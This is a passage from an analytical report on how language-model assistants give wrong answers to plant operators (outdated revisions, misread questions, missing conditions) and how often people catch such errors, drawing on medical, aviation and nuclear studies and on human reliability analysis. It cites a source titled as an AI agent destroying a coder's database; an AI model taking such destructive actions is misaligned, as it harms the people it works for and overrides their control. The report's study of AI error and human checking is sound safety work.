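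*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) measured the effect with 100 questions about 34 software documents. Twenty of the questions asked what a particular version contained. An ordinary search tool got 11 of those right, and the paper's own tool, which records the version of each passage and filters the search by it, got all 20. But operators seldom name a revision when they ask for a limit, so a plant's tool would also need a rule for which revision applies. Deleting old revisions from the index would be simpler, but twin units may be on different revisions, and investigators need the old ones.

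A document can also be current but belong to another unit or plant. The water level that calls for feed and bleed was 27 percent in the NRC's example but 12 percent in the simulator study with the stuck gauges. An answer that gave the 12 percent figure to a crew at the NRC's example plant would be faithful to a real procedure, but the crew could start feed and bleed too late. Differences like this are normal. In *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, Fu and Gabriel (2026) describe an assistant that their company, GE Vernova, installed at two gas plants to answer questions about the programmed logic that controls and shuts down equipment. They built a separate map of that logic from each plant's own files because no two plants have identical configurations.

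Finally, the procedure can be the right revision for the right unit even though the plant does not meet its entry conditions, the plant conditions that must hold before anyone uses it. Suppose the fictional plant has a separate procedure for cooling the vessel when it is partly drained, with a limit of 30 °C per hour. The operator mentions that the vessel is partly drained, but the search returns step 14 because its wording is closest to the question, and the model answers 50 instead of 30. Models make this kind of mistake even when given the whole document, as the test with fault-finding flowcharts showed.

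### What revision numbers, dates and entry conditions reveal

A revision number helps only if the reader knows which revision is current. "Under revision 4" will alert someone who remembers that revision 5 came out in the spring, but to anyone else it may make the answer look more careful. The operator needs the plant's list of current documents, or a tool that checks the list and prints "revision 4, superseded" beside the answer. An ordinary search tool is a poor substitute. The one that Huwiler and colleagues tested answered only 7 of 20 questions about which versions existed and similar details.

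The revision with the highest number isn't always the one in force. Suppose the plant has approved a revision 6 that takes effect after the next maintenance shutdown, during which workers will fit a larger relief line. Revision 5 applies until then, and only revision 6's effective date shows this.

An answer can also cite the new revision but keep some of the old content. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the updated text of medical guidelines and asked for recommendations. The models identified the change in guidance more often than they fully applied it, with a gap of 20.1 percentage points for the strongest model. A small model, Qwen3-4B, identified the revision in 90.8 percent of its responses but fully incorporated it in only 58.5 percent. Telling it to prioritise the revised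 evidence reduced the outdated content it kept but did not significantly improve full incorporation. In the cooldown example, such an answer might correctly cite revision 5 and its limit of 50 °C but omit a valve check introduced in that revision. The citation would reassure an operator who checked only for an old revision.

Even the latest revision of a procedure can omit a change to the plant. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) describes a maintenance event that involved no AI. A procedure told a technician to isolate the power supply from a cabinet at position E-07 in an electrical room. A recent modification had renumbered the positions, so the old E-07 was now E-09, but nobody had updated the procedure. The cabinets looked alike and some labels were out of date. The technician cut the power at E-08, causing an equipment outage. A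 language model could have quoted that procedure perfectly and given its latest revision number. Only a check against the room or the modification record could have exposed the error.

Entry conditions are easier to compare with the plant because instruments measure many of them. If the procedure requires a full vessel and the level gauge reads 60 percent, the mismatch is plain. But entry conditions usually come at the front of a procedure, so a link that opens it at step 14 skips them. Printing them with every answer would add a line or two and let the operator check them against the panels.

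*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on cancer treatment, points out that outdated advice is harder to detect when the model supports it with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. If the model defended the 80 °C limit with the stress calculation behind revision 4, an engineer could follow the calculation, find no mistake, and still not learn that the plant had since tightened the limit.

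### An outdated wiki at Amazon

Amazon has described a case in software operations that seems to fit this kind. Its retail website had several outages in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in one week. One of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* cites reports of 120,000 lost orders from an outage on March 2 and 6.3 million from another on March 5.

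Amazon's retail technology staff discussed the outages at a meeting on March 10. An internal document for the meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times, which saw both versions, also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

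Amazon then published a correction, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, that none had involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval rules for engineers who work with AI. In the one incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki." The company maintained that the cause was unrelated to AI. It blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to affect more than it should have, and said it had since updated its internal guidance.

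The outdated wiki therefore accounts for one incident at most. The company called the outages separate and unrelated and did not say which one involved the wiki, so neither figure for lost orders can be attributed to the wiki without further evidence.

The company and the press disagree less than the headlines suggest. An engineer can make an error because of bad advice, and a system with weak safeguards can then spread the effects. In HRA terms, the advice would be an influence on the human error, and the missing safeguard would be a lost chance to contain it. The company's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is harder to reconcile with its own description of the advice, and it had an obvious interest in playing down the role of its tools. But the press accounts of a wider pattern rest on internal documents and do not settle how much AI contributed, as Nolan (2026) shows by setting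 the two versions side by side in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*.

The word "inferred" also leaves some doubt about the kind of error. If the tool passed on an instruction that was right when someone wrote the wiki page, the advice was an outdated procedure, and the best cue would have been the date of the last edit, which wikis usually record. If the tool drew a conclusion that the page never supported, the advice was partly a fabrication, and opening the page could have exposed it. Amazon has not said whether the tool showed the engineer its source.

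Internal documents reported in the press describe a 90-day programme of stricter reviews and more documentation before changes go live on about 335 critical retail systems. Canadian Occupational Safety presents it as a way to keep a single mistake from cascading. Such protection does not depend on anyone noticing that the advice is out of date, and it works equally well against bad advice from a colleague.

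### How a correct answer meets the wrong question

People leave many details out of their questions because a colleague in the same room would fill them in. A language model also fills them in, but with whatever is most likely given the text it has.

| What goes wrong | The operator types | The operator means | The model gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Rate limit for the vessel? | The limit for cooling down | The limit for heating up |
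| Missing context | How do I restart the cooling pump? | After a shutdown caused by vibration | The routine start-up steps |
| Wrong equipment | What does V-12 isolate? | V-12 on unit 2 | The function of V-12 on unit 1 |
| Wrong mode | What pressure should I hold? | During cooldown | The pressure for full power |
| Drift | And the limit now? | Cooling, which has just begun | The heating limit discussed earlier |

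Drift is a particular risk in long conversations. The crew's attention shifts as plant conditions change, but the conversation still contains the earlier topic and readings that may be forty minutes old. The operator may type "it" to mean the pump that just stopped when most of the preceding text is about a different pump.

An answer for the wrong unit can come from misapplying a procedure or misreading the question. If the operator wrote "unit 2" and the tool used a unit 1 procedure, it misapplied the procedure. If the operator did not name a unit and the model assumed the wrong one, it misread the question. Better document filtering could help with the first error but not the second, because the operator gave no unit number to filter by.

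A misread question may be the easiest of the five kinds to expose, because the operator knows what they meant to ask. They can catch the mistake without a second document if the answer makes its subject clear. Most operators who are about to cool the vessel on unit 2 would notice the mistake if the answer were "The heat-up limit for the unit 1 vessel is 70 °C per hour", but not if it were only "70 °C per hour".

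A medical case shows how long an answer without that context can go unchallenged. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and consulted ChatGPT. He was a patient acting alone, without a trained operator's procedures and colleagues. He then replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online, and ate it for three months. He came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and developed hallucinations. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the reference range. He recovered over a three-week stay.

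According to the case report, the man said he had read that bromide could take the place of chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning." It is unclear whether ChatGPT's answer included that qualification or the doctors added it. They could not obtain the conversation log, so nobody can establish what he asked or what ChatGPT replied. If he asked generally about substitutes for chloride, the answer could have been sound chemistry for a question he did not mean. If he said he wanted to eat the substitute, recommending bromide would have been a different and worse mistake.

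When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer contained a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. When asked about the case, OpenAI pointed to its terms of service, which exclude diagnosis and treatment, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*.

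The hospital's routine blood test can count bromide as chloride, so at first it showed too much chloride, which the man had stopped eating. The doctors worked out that the substance was bromide from a balance of salts that looked impossible and a call to poison control specialists. A question about the purpose of the swap, before he bought anything, might have prevented the poisoning.

### How often models ask for missing context

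The best figures on asking questions come from messages between patients and doctors. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' replies with language models' drafts, using messages from a hospital system's online portal. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies and about medication in 30 percent. Three small models without special instructions asked about symptoms in 2 percent of their drafts and about medication in 5 percent. The models tended to answer instead, and 89 percent of their drafts contained a medical assessment, compared with 34 percent of the clinicians' replies.

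Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft reply told her that the medication might require some adjustment in diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. The advice about diet might have been reasonable for a patient who had already ruled out pregnancy.

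The gap may be somewhat smaller in ordinary practice, because for two of the three sets of messages the researchers paid clinicians to write replies using a list of useful themes that included questions about symptoms and medication. The figures for asking questions cover only the three small models, although the researchers tested larger commercial models on other measures. Small models are still relevant to plants. Fu and Gabriel had to use one that runs on a single server inside the plant because site rules don't allow operational data to leave.

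Simple instructions made a large difference. When Seegmiller and colleagues added a short explanation of the themes to the prompt, the models asked about symptoms in 26 percent of drafts and about medication in 13 percent. Training them on 144,000 real conversations left both figures at 2 percent, which suggests examples of good replies are not enough to teach a model when to ask. A training method that rewarded the themes raised the figures to 29 and 20 percent.

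An earlier analysis found that draft replies failed to fit the question more often than they gave false information. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025), two physicians reviewed 201 drafts from a tool based on GPT-3.5. They found fault with the information in 89 drafts. Of these, 58 failed to address what the patient needed to know and 21 were wrong, in the judgment of at least one physician. One patient asked about donating a kidney and got information about donating blood.

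The tool did ask questions, but 60 drafts contained ones that were out of place or redundant, and only 43 contained useful ones. GPT-3.5 is an old model and had little access to the patients' records, so newer tools should do better. The result still suggests that an assistant shouldn't be judged by how often it asks questions. An operator who has to answer three pointless questions during an accident will soon stop reading them all, even the important ones.

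The models in the test on electric power networks often failed to point out that a question lacked necessary information. But Lim and colleagues report that the assistant on their reactor testbed asked for more information in ambiguous scenarios instead of making assumptions. The assistant used GPT-4o, so even a fairly old model can do this in the right set-up, but a single test scenario is weak evidence that it does so reliably.

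The assistant at the gas plants relies less on the language model. In one turbine controller, a block of logic called RUNG_1 occurs in more than 150 different contexts. If an engineer asks about it by that name, ordinary software lists the possible locations and prompts the engineer to choose one. If the name does not exist, the software stops and reports that it found nothing. The assistant handles eight kinds of request and declines the rest, so it does not force an unusual question into the nearest category. The name check works because the control logic has a complete list of names. No such list exists for a question like "Is it safe to continue?", so a language model would have to detect that something was missing without that check.

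### Why alarms rarely fail in these ways

An alarm is tied to one tag, the label that identifies a particular instrument or piece of equipment, and it responds to the plant's current state. A high-temperature alarm on one pump cannot give the temperature of a pump at another plant, or of the same pump in 2019. It also doesn't respond to typed questions. Engineers decided what it should detect when they designed it.

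A few alarm faults loosely resemble a misapplied procedure. A low-flow alarm may sound for a pump that the crew has deliberately switched off, or a threshold may be out of date because nobody changed it after a modification. These faults tend to recur in the same form, so operators learn to recognize them and a technician can correct the setting. A model, however, may answer from revision 5 of a procedure in the morning and revision 4 in the afternoon because the operator phrased the question differently. Alarms have no close counterpart to a misread question.

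The readings that expose a false alarm seldom conflict with an answer that gives an outdated cooling limit or a heat-up limit. To catch these errors, operators have to compare the answer with the list of current documents, the plant's present condition, or their own intention.

### Restating the question before answering it

Control rooms use three-way communication to catch misunderstandings. A supervisor gives an instruction, the operator repeats it back, and the supervisor confirms it before the operator acts. If the supervisor said "V-12" and the operator heard "V-20," the repetition reveals the difference. An assistant could similarly restate the operator's question and wait for confirmation before answering.

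The comparison is imperfect because repeating the words works between people who share training, can see the same panels and mostly risk mishearing each other. A model receives the typed words exactly, so it gains little by repeating them. "You are asking for the rate limit for the vessel" is accurate but does not resolve the ambiguity. Lee and colleagues counted restating a patient's key phrases as a strength, but found that some of their drafts repeated phrases and still missed the point of the question.

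A useful restatement would include the assumptions that the operator did not type, such as "the cooldown limit for the unit 2 vessel, now full, under revision 5," so that the operator can reject any that are wrong. It would expose a question misread as being about heat-up, the wrong unit, or outdated information about the plant's condition. The revision number might also help an alert operator catch an outdated document. Asking the operator to choose between "cooling down" and "heating up" might work even better, because people can confirm a long sentence without reading it.

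Confirmation takes perhaps five or ten seconds per question. That delay doesn't matter when a crew is planning a cooldown, and it is acceptable once or twice during feed and bleed. If the assistant asked for confirmation every time, operators would probably start to confirm by reflex, so it makes sense to ask only when the question has more than one plausible reading or a wrong answer could do serious harm. The assistant can still print its assumptions above every answer. There seem to be no trials of either practice with plant crews.

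Restating also cannot correct an operator who is mistaken about the plant. If the operator believes the leak is on unit 2 when it is on unit 1, the assistant will restate "unit 2" and the operator will confirm it. A colleague who repeats back an instruction may glance at the panel and object.

A model could also restate the question correctly and then answer a different one, since it generates the restatement and the answer separately. Software can reduce this risk by limiting the search to the details the operator has confirmed. Once the operator has confirmed unit 2, cooldown and revision 5, the tool would retrieve only passages with those labels, much as the gas-plant assistant looks up the exact block the engineer has picked. The people who keep the plant's documents up to date would then have to make sure the labels are right.

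## How often do people catch wrong advice, and does the kind of error matter?

Cues to a wrong answer, such as the missing step 14b or the old revision number, help only if someone notices them. Since the 1980s, HRA has included estimates of how often one person misses another's error, and a few recent experiments have measured how often doctors miss errors in AI advice. The doctors missed far more errors than HRA's usual figure for a routine check would suggest. However, none of the experiments can be used to rank the five kinds of wrong answer by how often people catch them.

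### What HRA assumes about human checkers

The best-known estimates come from THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), the method that founded HRA. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in Sandia's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, published as a draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983. The handbook gives estimates of how often, in normal operation, a person told to check a colleague's work misses an error.

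| Type of check | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with written materials, such as a list of valve positions | 0.1 |
| The same check without written materials | 0.2 |
| Special one-off check, with something to alert the checker | 0.05 |
| Check that requires active participation, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 |
| Routine check by the other member of a two-person team, or by a second checker | 0.5 |
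| Check of equipment whose state affects the checker's own safety | 0.001 |

Each figure is a median with an error factor of 5. Analysts divide the median by this factor to get the 5th percentile and multiply by it to get the 95th, according to a companion guide from the NRC. The chance of missing an error in a routine check with written materials could therefore plausibly range from 2 to 50 percent. Swain and Guttmann had few counts of real checking errors, so they relied heavily on their own judgement and on data from other kinds of work.

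The handbook's estimates vary by a factor of 500 with the type of check but hardly depend on the kind of error. The main exception is partly open valves, which the handbook treats as much harder to notice if nothing on the valve shows its position. This is a useful precedent for treating wrong answers differently according to how easy they are to notice.

No row of the table quite describes an operator reading a language model's answer. Comparing the answer with revision 5 resembles a routine check with written materials, and deciding from memory that it looks right resembles a routine check without them. But the handbook assumes that someone has given the checker the job of finding errors, whereas an operator who asks a model for the cooldown limit is only trying to learn the limit.

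For accidents, the NRC guide instead estimates how much the second person depends on the first. In its worked example, two operators are in the control room after a leak of reactor coolant. One spends most of the time on the telephone, directing a colleague elsewhere in the plant, and largely trusts the other to carry out the steps at the panels. The guide estimates that the operator on the telephone would catch about half of the other's errors, and calls this high dependence. An operator who trusts a language model because they have other work to do is in much the same position.

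Extra checkers help less than they would if their errors were independent. SPAR-H, as an NRC training course presents it, treats a third error in a row as at least moderately dependent on the earlier ones and a fourth as at least highly dependent. Under its formulas, a checker who would miss 10 percent of errors if working independently would miss 23 percent at moderate dependence and 55 percent at high dependence.

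Whether people catch an error also depends on when they see the answer. *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), an article from the safety consultancy Human Reliability, distinguishes independent checks from primed ones, in which the second person already knows the first person's result. Priming can lead checkers to confirm what they have been told, so they find fewer errors. Anyone who reads a model's answer and then looks for mistakes in it is making a primed check. To check independently, the operator would have to look up the limit before seeing the answer, and would then have little need for the model.

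Even a careful check can fail if the checkers use the wrong document. The NRC course describes a 1991 case in which a hospital was about to give a patient the last of five radiation treatments for cancer of the nasal septum. A physicist who had not treated this patient before picked up another patient's chart and programmed the machine from it. The physicist and a resident physician then checked the printout against the same wrong chart and confirmed that they matched.

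As the treatment began, an observer asked how long it would take. The resident said about a minute and a half, and the physicist said more than 400 seconds. Because their answers differed, the resident went back to the chart, and they reprogrammed the machine. The patient's lips had received an unintended dose, with no adverse effects by the time investigators visited. The two-person check was the kind that catches a wrong number, but it missed the misapplied document. They discovered the error after the treatment had started, because the two of them expected different treatment times.

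### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

The most direct evidence about language models comes from American primary care. In a second 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, 20 physicians worked through 18 simulated messages from patients. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

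- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each of the four faulty drafts, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). No draft was missed more often than the diabetes case, which only five physicians caught. The average physician missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one fixed all four.

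For each faulty draft, 35 to 45 percent of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent it unchanged. Since at least 13 missed the error, between four and eight must have edited the draft but left the error in, perhaps softening the tone or adding a line about an appointment. A plant's log of how often operators changed a model's answers would therefore be a poor measure of how often they checked them.

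These miss rates are several times the 0.1 or 0.2 that THERP gives for a routine check, and higher than the 0.5 it gives for a second checker. They fall within or near the handbook's wide uncertainty ranges, and a doctor clearing an inbox is doing a different task from an operator checking valves. Even so, applying the table's 0.1 to a language model's answers would be optimistic.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that in the survey afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75 percent that they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, physicians might miss an even larger share of a better model's errors, because fewer of its drafts would be faulty than in this study, where more than a fifth were.

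### Can four drafts separate the kinds?

The four errors fit the five kinds fairly well. The misspelled medication belongs with wrong numbers, since a wrong name is like a wrong value. The vaccine guidance is outdated. The other two drafts have missing content, as one leaves out a warning and the other an alternative diagnosis. The study had no example of a misread question and no clear fabrication.

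Twenty physicians are too few to show that the kind of error makes no difference, even though the number who missed the error in each draft varied only from 13 to 15. If 13 out of 20 miss an error, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere between 43 and 82 percent. For 15 out of 20, the range is 53 to 89 percent. One kind of error could be much harder to catch than another and still produce these results.

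The typo and the outdated guidance each appeared in only one draft, which is a separate problem that a larger sample of physicians would not solve. With one example of each, nobody can separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of its topic. A doctor who had given vaccinations that morning would probably know the current guidance, and one who seldom saw children might not think of ketoacidosis. The errors also differed in severity. A misspelled drug name may be harmless if the patient recognises it, and some physicians may have seen the typo and left it uncorrected.

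The study does show that none of the four errors was so obvious that physicians reliably corrected it. Checking the source would expose outdated guidance in a minute or two, but most of the physicians either didn't check or didn't act on what they found. They could have caught the error in the diabetes draft without checking a source, because the patient's symptoms were in the message.

### Why real use may look different

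In live use, clinicians have left most AI drafts unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of drafted replies to patients. In three hospital pilots, staff used 12, 17.5 and 20 percent of the drafts. In the pilot with 17.5 percent use, staff used only 2.6 percent of the drafts with little or no editing. A wrong draft that nobody uses can't do much harm, so Biro's results don't mean two-thirds of all errors reach patients.

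This is only partly reassuring. Clinicians presumably keep the drafts that look best, and a draft with a plausible error or a missing warning can look very good. They could also easily write the reply themselves, whereas an operator who is asking because the procedure is hard to find has no easy alternative. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them, but the physicians in the simulation showed how easily an edit can fail to fix what is wrong with a draft.

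Some reviewers do much better. According to *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. If those figures are comparable, about one error in eight survived, which is close to THERP's 0.1. But a doctor reviewing these notes has two advantages over an operator asking about an unfamiliar procedure. Misheard words often make no sense in their sentence, and a doctor who was in the room knows what the note should contain.

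User surveys can't measure how many errors people miss, because users can report only the errors they notice. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes. Forty-four percent said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of their notes, and 57 percent said they corrected errors often or almost always. If doctors at a practice report few errors, the scribe might be excellent, or the doctors might trust it too much to notice its mistakes. To measure a miss rate, someone other than the user has to know where the errors are, which is simplest to arrange by planting them.

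### A randomised trial with planted errors

Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025). Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half saw the recommendations unaltered.

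Physicians who received the unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those who received the flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Both averages include the three cases in which everyone got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered scores by between 23 and 28 points on the cases where it appeared. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so general training did not remove the problem.

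The model's age matters less here than in a test of accuracy, because the researchers chose the errors. The trial is less useful for HRA because its main result is the average effect of flawed recommendations on diagnosis, not a separate detection rate for invented findings, missing diagnoses or wrong values. The scores also reflect only a physician's final answer, so they don't distinguish someone who spotted the error from someone who never relied on the recommendation. That difference matters to a designer, who would want to encourage physicians to spot errors but could not count on them to ignore the recommendation.

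The trials by Everett and Wu are larger, but they tested whether a model's ordinary advice, good and bad together, helped overall. A tool can raise the average score and still mislead people badly when it is wrong, as happened with the students in Skitka's flight simulator study.

### Advice compared with status information

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested whether a faulty aid is more dangerous when it gives advice or when it describes the situation. They used aircraft icing as the test case. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but they call for different responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the situation worse.

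Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do about it. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the display was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. The loss was especially large with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be the safer choice unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

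One likely reason is that a pilot with a status display still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft is not behaving as the display indicates. A pilot given a command can act without working out the response. Language models can give either kind of answer: "The vessel is cooling at 48 °C per hour" is status information, and "stop the injection pumps" is a command. A procedure limit is somewhere in between, because it doesn't describe the plant's present state, but the operator acts on it almost directly.

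*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) found something similar in a slower task. Thirty airline pilots replanned flights around bad weather using one of three versions of a computer tool. The simplest version let pilots sketch their own routes and showed the consequences. Another also searched for routes that met constraints the pilot had set, and the most automated version proposed a route without being asked. The proposals could be poor in situations the designers had not allowed for. Pilots who saw a proposal early tended to let it influence how they judged the weather and the alternatives, and were more inclined to accept a poor route than pilots who had explored for themselves.

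The pilots in this study were experienced and had the relevant weather information in front of them, so ignorance does not explain the result. The result is closer to what can happen when a language model names a leak as the reason for a falling tank level and people consider fewer other causes. It also suggests that when an answer arrives could matter as much as what it says, at least when the answer leaves out alternatives. However, Everett's trial found no clear overall benefit from making doctors answer first, so it is less certain that this remedy works than that the problem exists.

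Neither aviation experiment sorted errors into the five kinds or similar ones. Both used aids built for a narrow task, and the aids' errors were wrong classifications or poor routes. A command display, for example, can't cite a superseded manual or answer a question the pilot did not ask.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

There is even less evidence from nuclear work. Hildebrandt's *Human Reliability Analysis*, which tries three HRA methods on AI-assisted operations, reports that no empirical data from nuclear evaluations of AI existed as of April 2026, so all its numbers are illustrative. The tests of language models on nuclear calculations, licensing questions and a reactor testbed measured the models' accuracy and involved no operators using the answers.

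An experiment to fill this gap would plant all five kinds of wrong answer and make them equally harmful. Otherwise, people might catch fabrications more often simply because the researchers had invented more alarming ones. For the vessel cooldown, for example, the researchers could write fictional procedures so that every wrong answer would lead the operator to cool the vessel at 70 °C per hour when the limit is 50.

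| Kind | The model's answer | What the fictional documents say |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Step 14b permits 70 °C per hour if both cooling pumps are running. | There is no step 14b, and the limit is always 50. |
| Missing content | Cool at up to 70 °C per hour. | The limit is 70 at first but drops to 50 once the vessel is below 150 °C. |
| Outdated or misapplied procedure | Under revision 4, cool at up to 70 °C per hour. | Revision 5 has lowered the limit to 50. |
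| Wrong number | Under revision 5, cool at up to 70 °C per hour. | Revision 5 gives 50. |
| Misread question | The limit for this vessel is 70 °C per hour. | The limit is 70 for heating up and 50 for cooling down. |

Every run would start with the vessel just above 150 °C, so that the missing condition soon mattered. The researchers would need several scenarios like this one, on different equipment, and across the group of participants each kind of error would have to appear in every scenario. That would avoid the problem in Biro's study, where the kind of error and the topic varied together.

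The researchers should score detection before and after action separately. An operator who opens revision 5 and corrects the limit has caught the error before acting. One who starts cooling at 70, sees too large a temperature difference across the vessel wall and slows down in time has caught it afterwards. The two scores could easily rank the kinds of error differently. A misread question might be easy to catch when reading the answer and a missing condition almost impossible, but once cooling began, the wall sensors would give the same readings in both cases. If crews still recovered more often from one kind than another then, the difference would have to come from what they believed. For example, a crew with a citation to revision 5 might decide that the sensor was faulty.

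A record of which documents each operator opened would help to explain why they missed wrong answers. It would separate operators who never opened the procedure, and need a reason to check it, from those who opened the right page but overlooked the condition, and need a clearer page. Most of the answers would also have to be correct, because otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Counting how often operators reject correct answers would show the downside of their vigilance.

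The hardest choice is how often the model should be wrong. If one answer in 20 is wrong, a participant would have to ask 100 questions to see each kind of error once, which takes more than three hours at two minutes per question. Researchers will be inclined to plant errors more often. Participants would then probably become more suspicious than a real crew, which would make the detection rates too high. The comparison between kinds of error might be less distorted than the rates.

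Sample size is also a difficulty. To distinguish a miss rate of 65 percent from one of 75 percent by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 330 wrong answers of each kind, even if every response were independent. Distinguishing 50 percent from 80 percent would take only about 40 of each. The simulator study with the stuck level gauges had ten crews, so licensed operators alone could not provide the larger sample. Engineering students on a simplified simulator could, and a smaller group of licensed operators could then repeat the conditions with the biggest differences.

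Small differences between the kinds would probably remain unresolved. That is tolerable for HRA, because an error people miss 75 percent of the time needs much the same treatment as one they miss 65 percent of the time. It is more useful for an analyst to know whether a crew is ten times as likely to miss one of the five kinds as another. The six experts who advised the NRC expected an even larger difference between an obviously wrong source and one that was not obviously wrong. A few dozen wrong answers of each kind would be enough to detect a difference that large.

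## How should human reliability analysis represent each kind?

An analyst can decide where a wrong answer belongs in a risk model before anyone has measured how often crews catch it. The choice affects what the analyst can later learn from the model, such as whether a plant would gain more from a more accurate assistant or a better check on its answers.

### Three ways to represent a wrong answer

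An analyst can give the wrong answer its own event in the model, followed by a human failure event whose probability depends on what the answer was. The total is then a weighted sum:

P(failure) = P(right answer) × P(failure, given a right answer) + the sum, over the five kinds, of P(wrong answer of that kind) × P(failure, given that kind)

A simpler version appears in Michael Hildebrandt's *Nuclear AI Wiki* (2026), a set of web pages drawn from six reports he wrote at IFE, a Norwegian research institute. Its *PSA Integration* page (PSA is another name for PRA) describes an event tree with four branches, one for each combination of the AI being right or wrong and the operator following or overriding it.

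Modeling a wrong answer as a separate event separates how often the assistant is wrong from how crews respond. It also lets one wrong answer lead to several human failures, as when an outdated procedure misleads both the control room and an operator elsewhere in the plant. But nobody knows the probability this requires, that the assistant will give each kind of wrong answer to the questions a crew would ask in this accident. The branches also oversimplify the crew's response. An operator may follow three steps of an answer and reject the fourth, and a crew that follows a wrong answer may still correct the mistake in time.

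Alternatively, the analyst can treat the assistant as a performance-influencing factor that raises the probability of a human failure event already in the model. This is the easiest option, and it captures the general effect of poor information on a crew. However, a factor cannot add a failure event that the model lacks, such as stopping the injection pumps during feed and bleed. A single factor for the assistant's reliability could also combine two opposite effects, because a better assistant may give fewer wrong answers but crews may be more likely to follow each one. Stein argues, from evidence in aviation, medicine and nuclear work, that even highly accurate systems lead experts to check less.

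The remaining option is to describe a context that makes the wrong action look right. For example, the advice to stop the injection pumps during feed and bleed fits the operators' goal of not filling the pressurizer. Describing the context explains why a competent crew might do something harmful, which neither a multiplier nor a branch labelled "AI wrong" can do. But even a convincing description doesn't show how often the situation will arise, and analysts have to find such contexts one at a time.

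The three options work best together. The analyst can search for dangerous contexts, add a separate event for the wrong answer, and use performance-influencing factors to estimate how often crews would fail after receiving it. Nuclear AI Wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* recommends a similar sequence: ATHEANA to find the dangerous scenarios, IDHEAS-ECA to analyse how the failure happens, and SPAR-H to calculate its probability. IDHEAS-ECA already produces a probability, so SPAR-H is probably useful only as a cross-check.

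### What IDHEAS-ECA calculates

The NRC divides the mental work behind an action into five functions. Detection is noticing cues or gathering information, and understanding is making sense of it. Decisionmaking is choosing a response, including judgements about numerical values, and action execution is carrying it out. Interteam coordination is how separate teams work together. An action fails if any function it needs fails.

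The overall human error probability is

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pc is the chance that one of the five functions fails even though the crew has enough time. Pt is the chance that the response takes longer than the time available even though the crew works at a normal pace and makes no mistakes. The formula gives P, the chance that at least one of these happens. For example, if Pc is 0.02 and Pt is 0.01, P is 0.0298. Time pressure belongs in Pc because it makes people err even when they have enough time.

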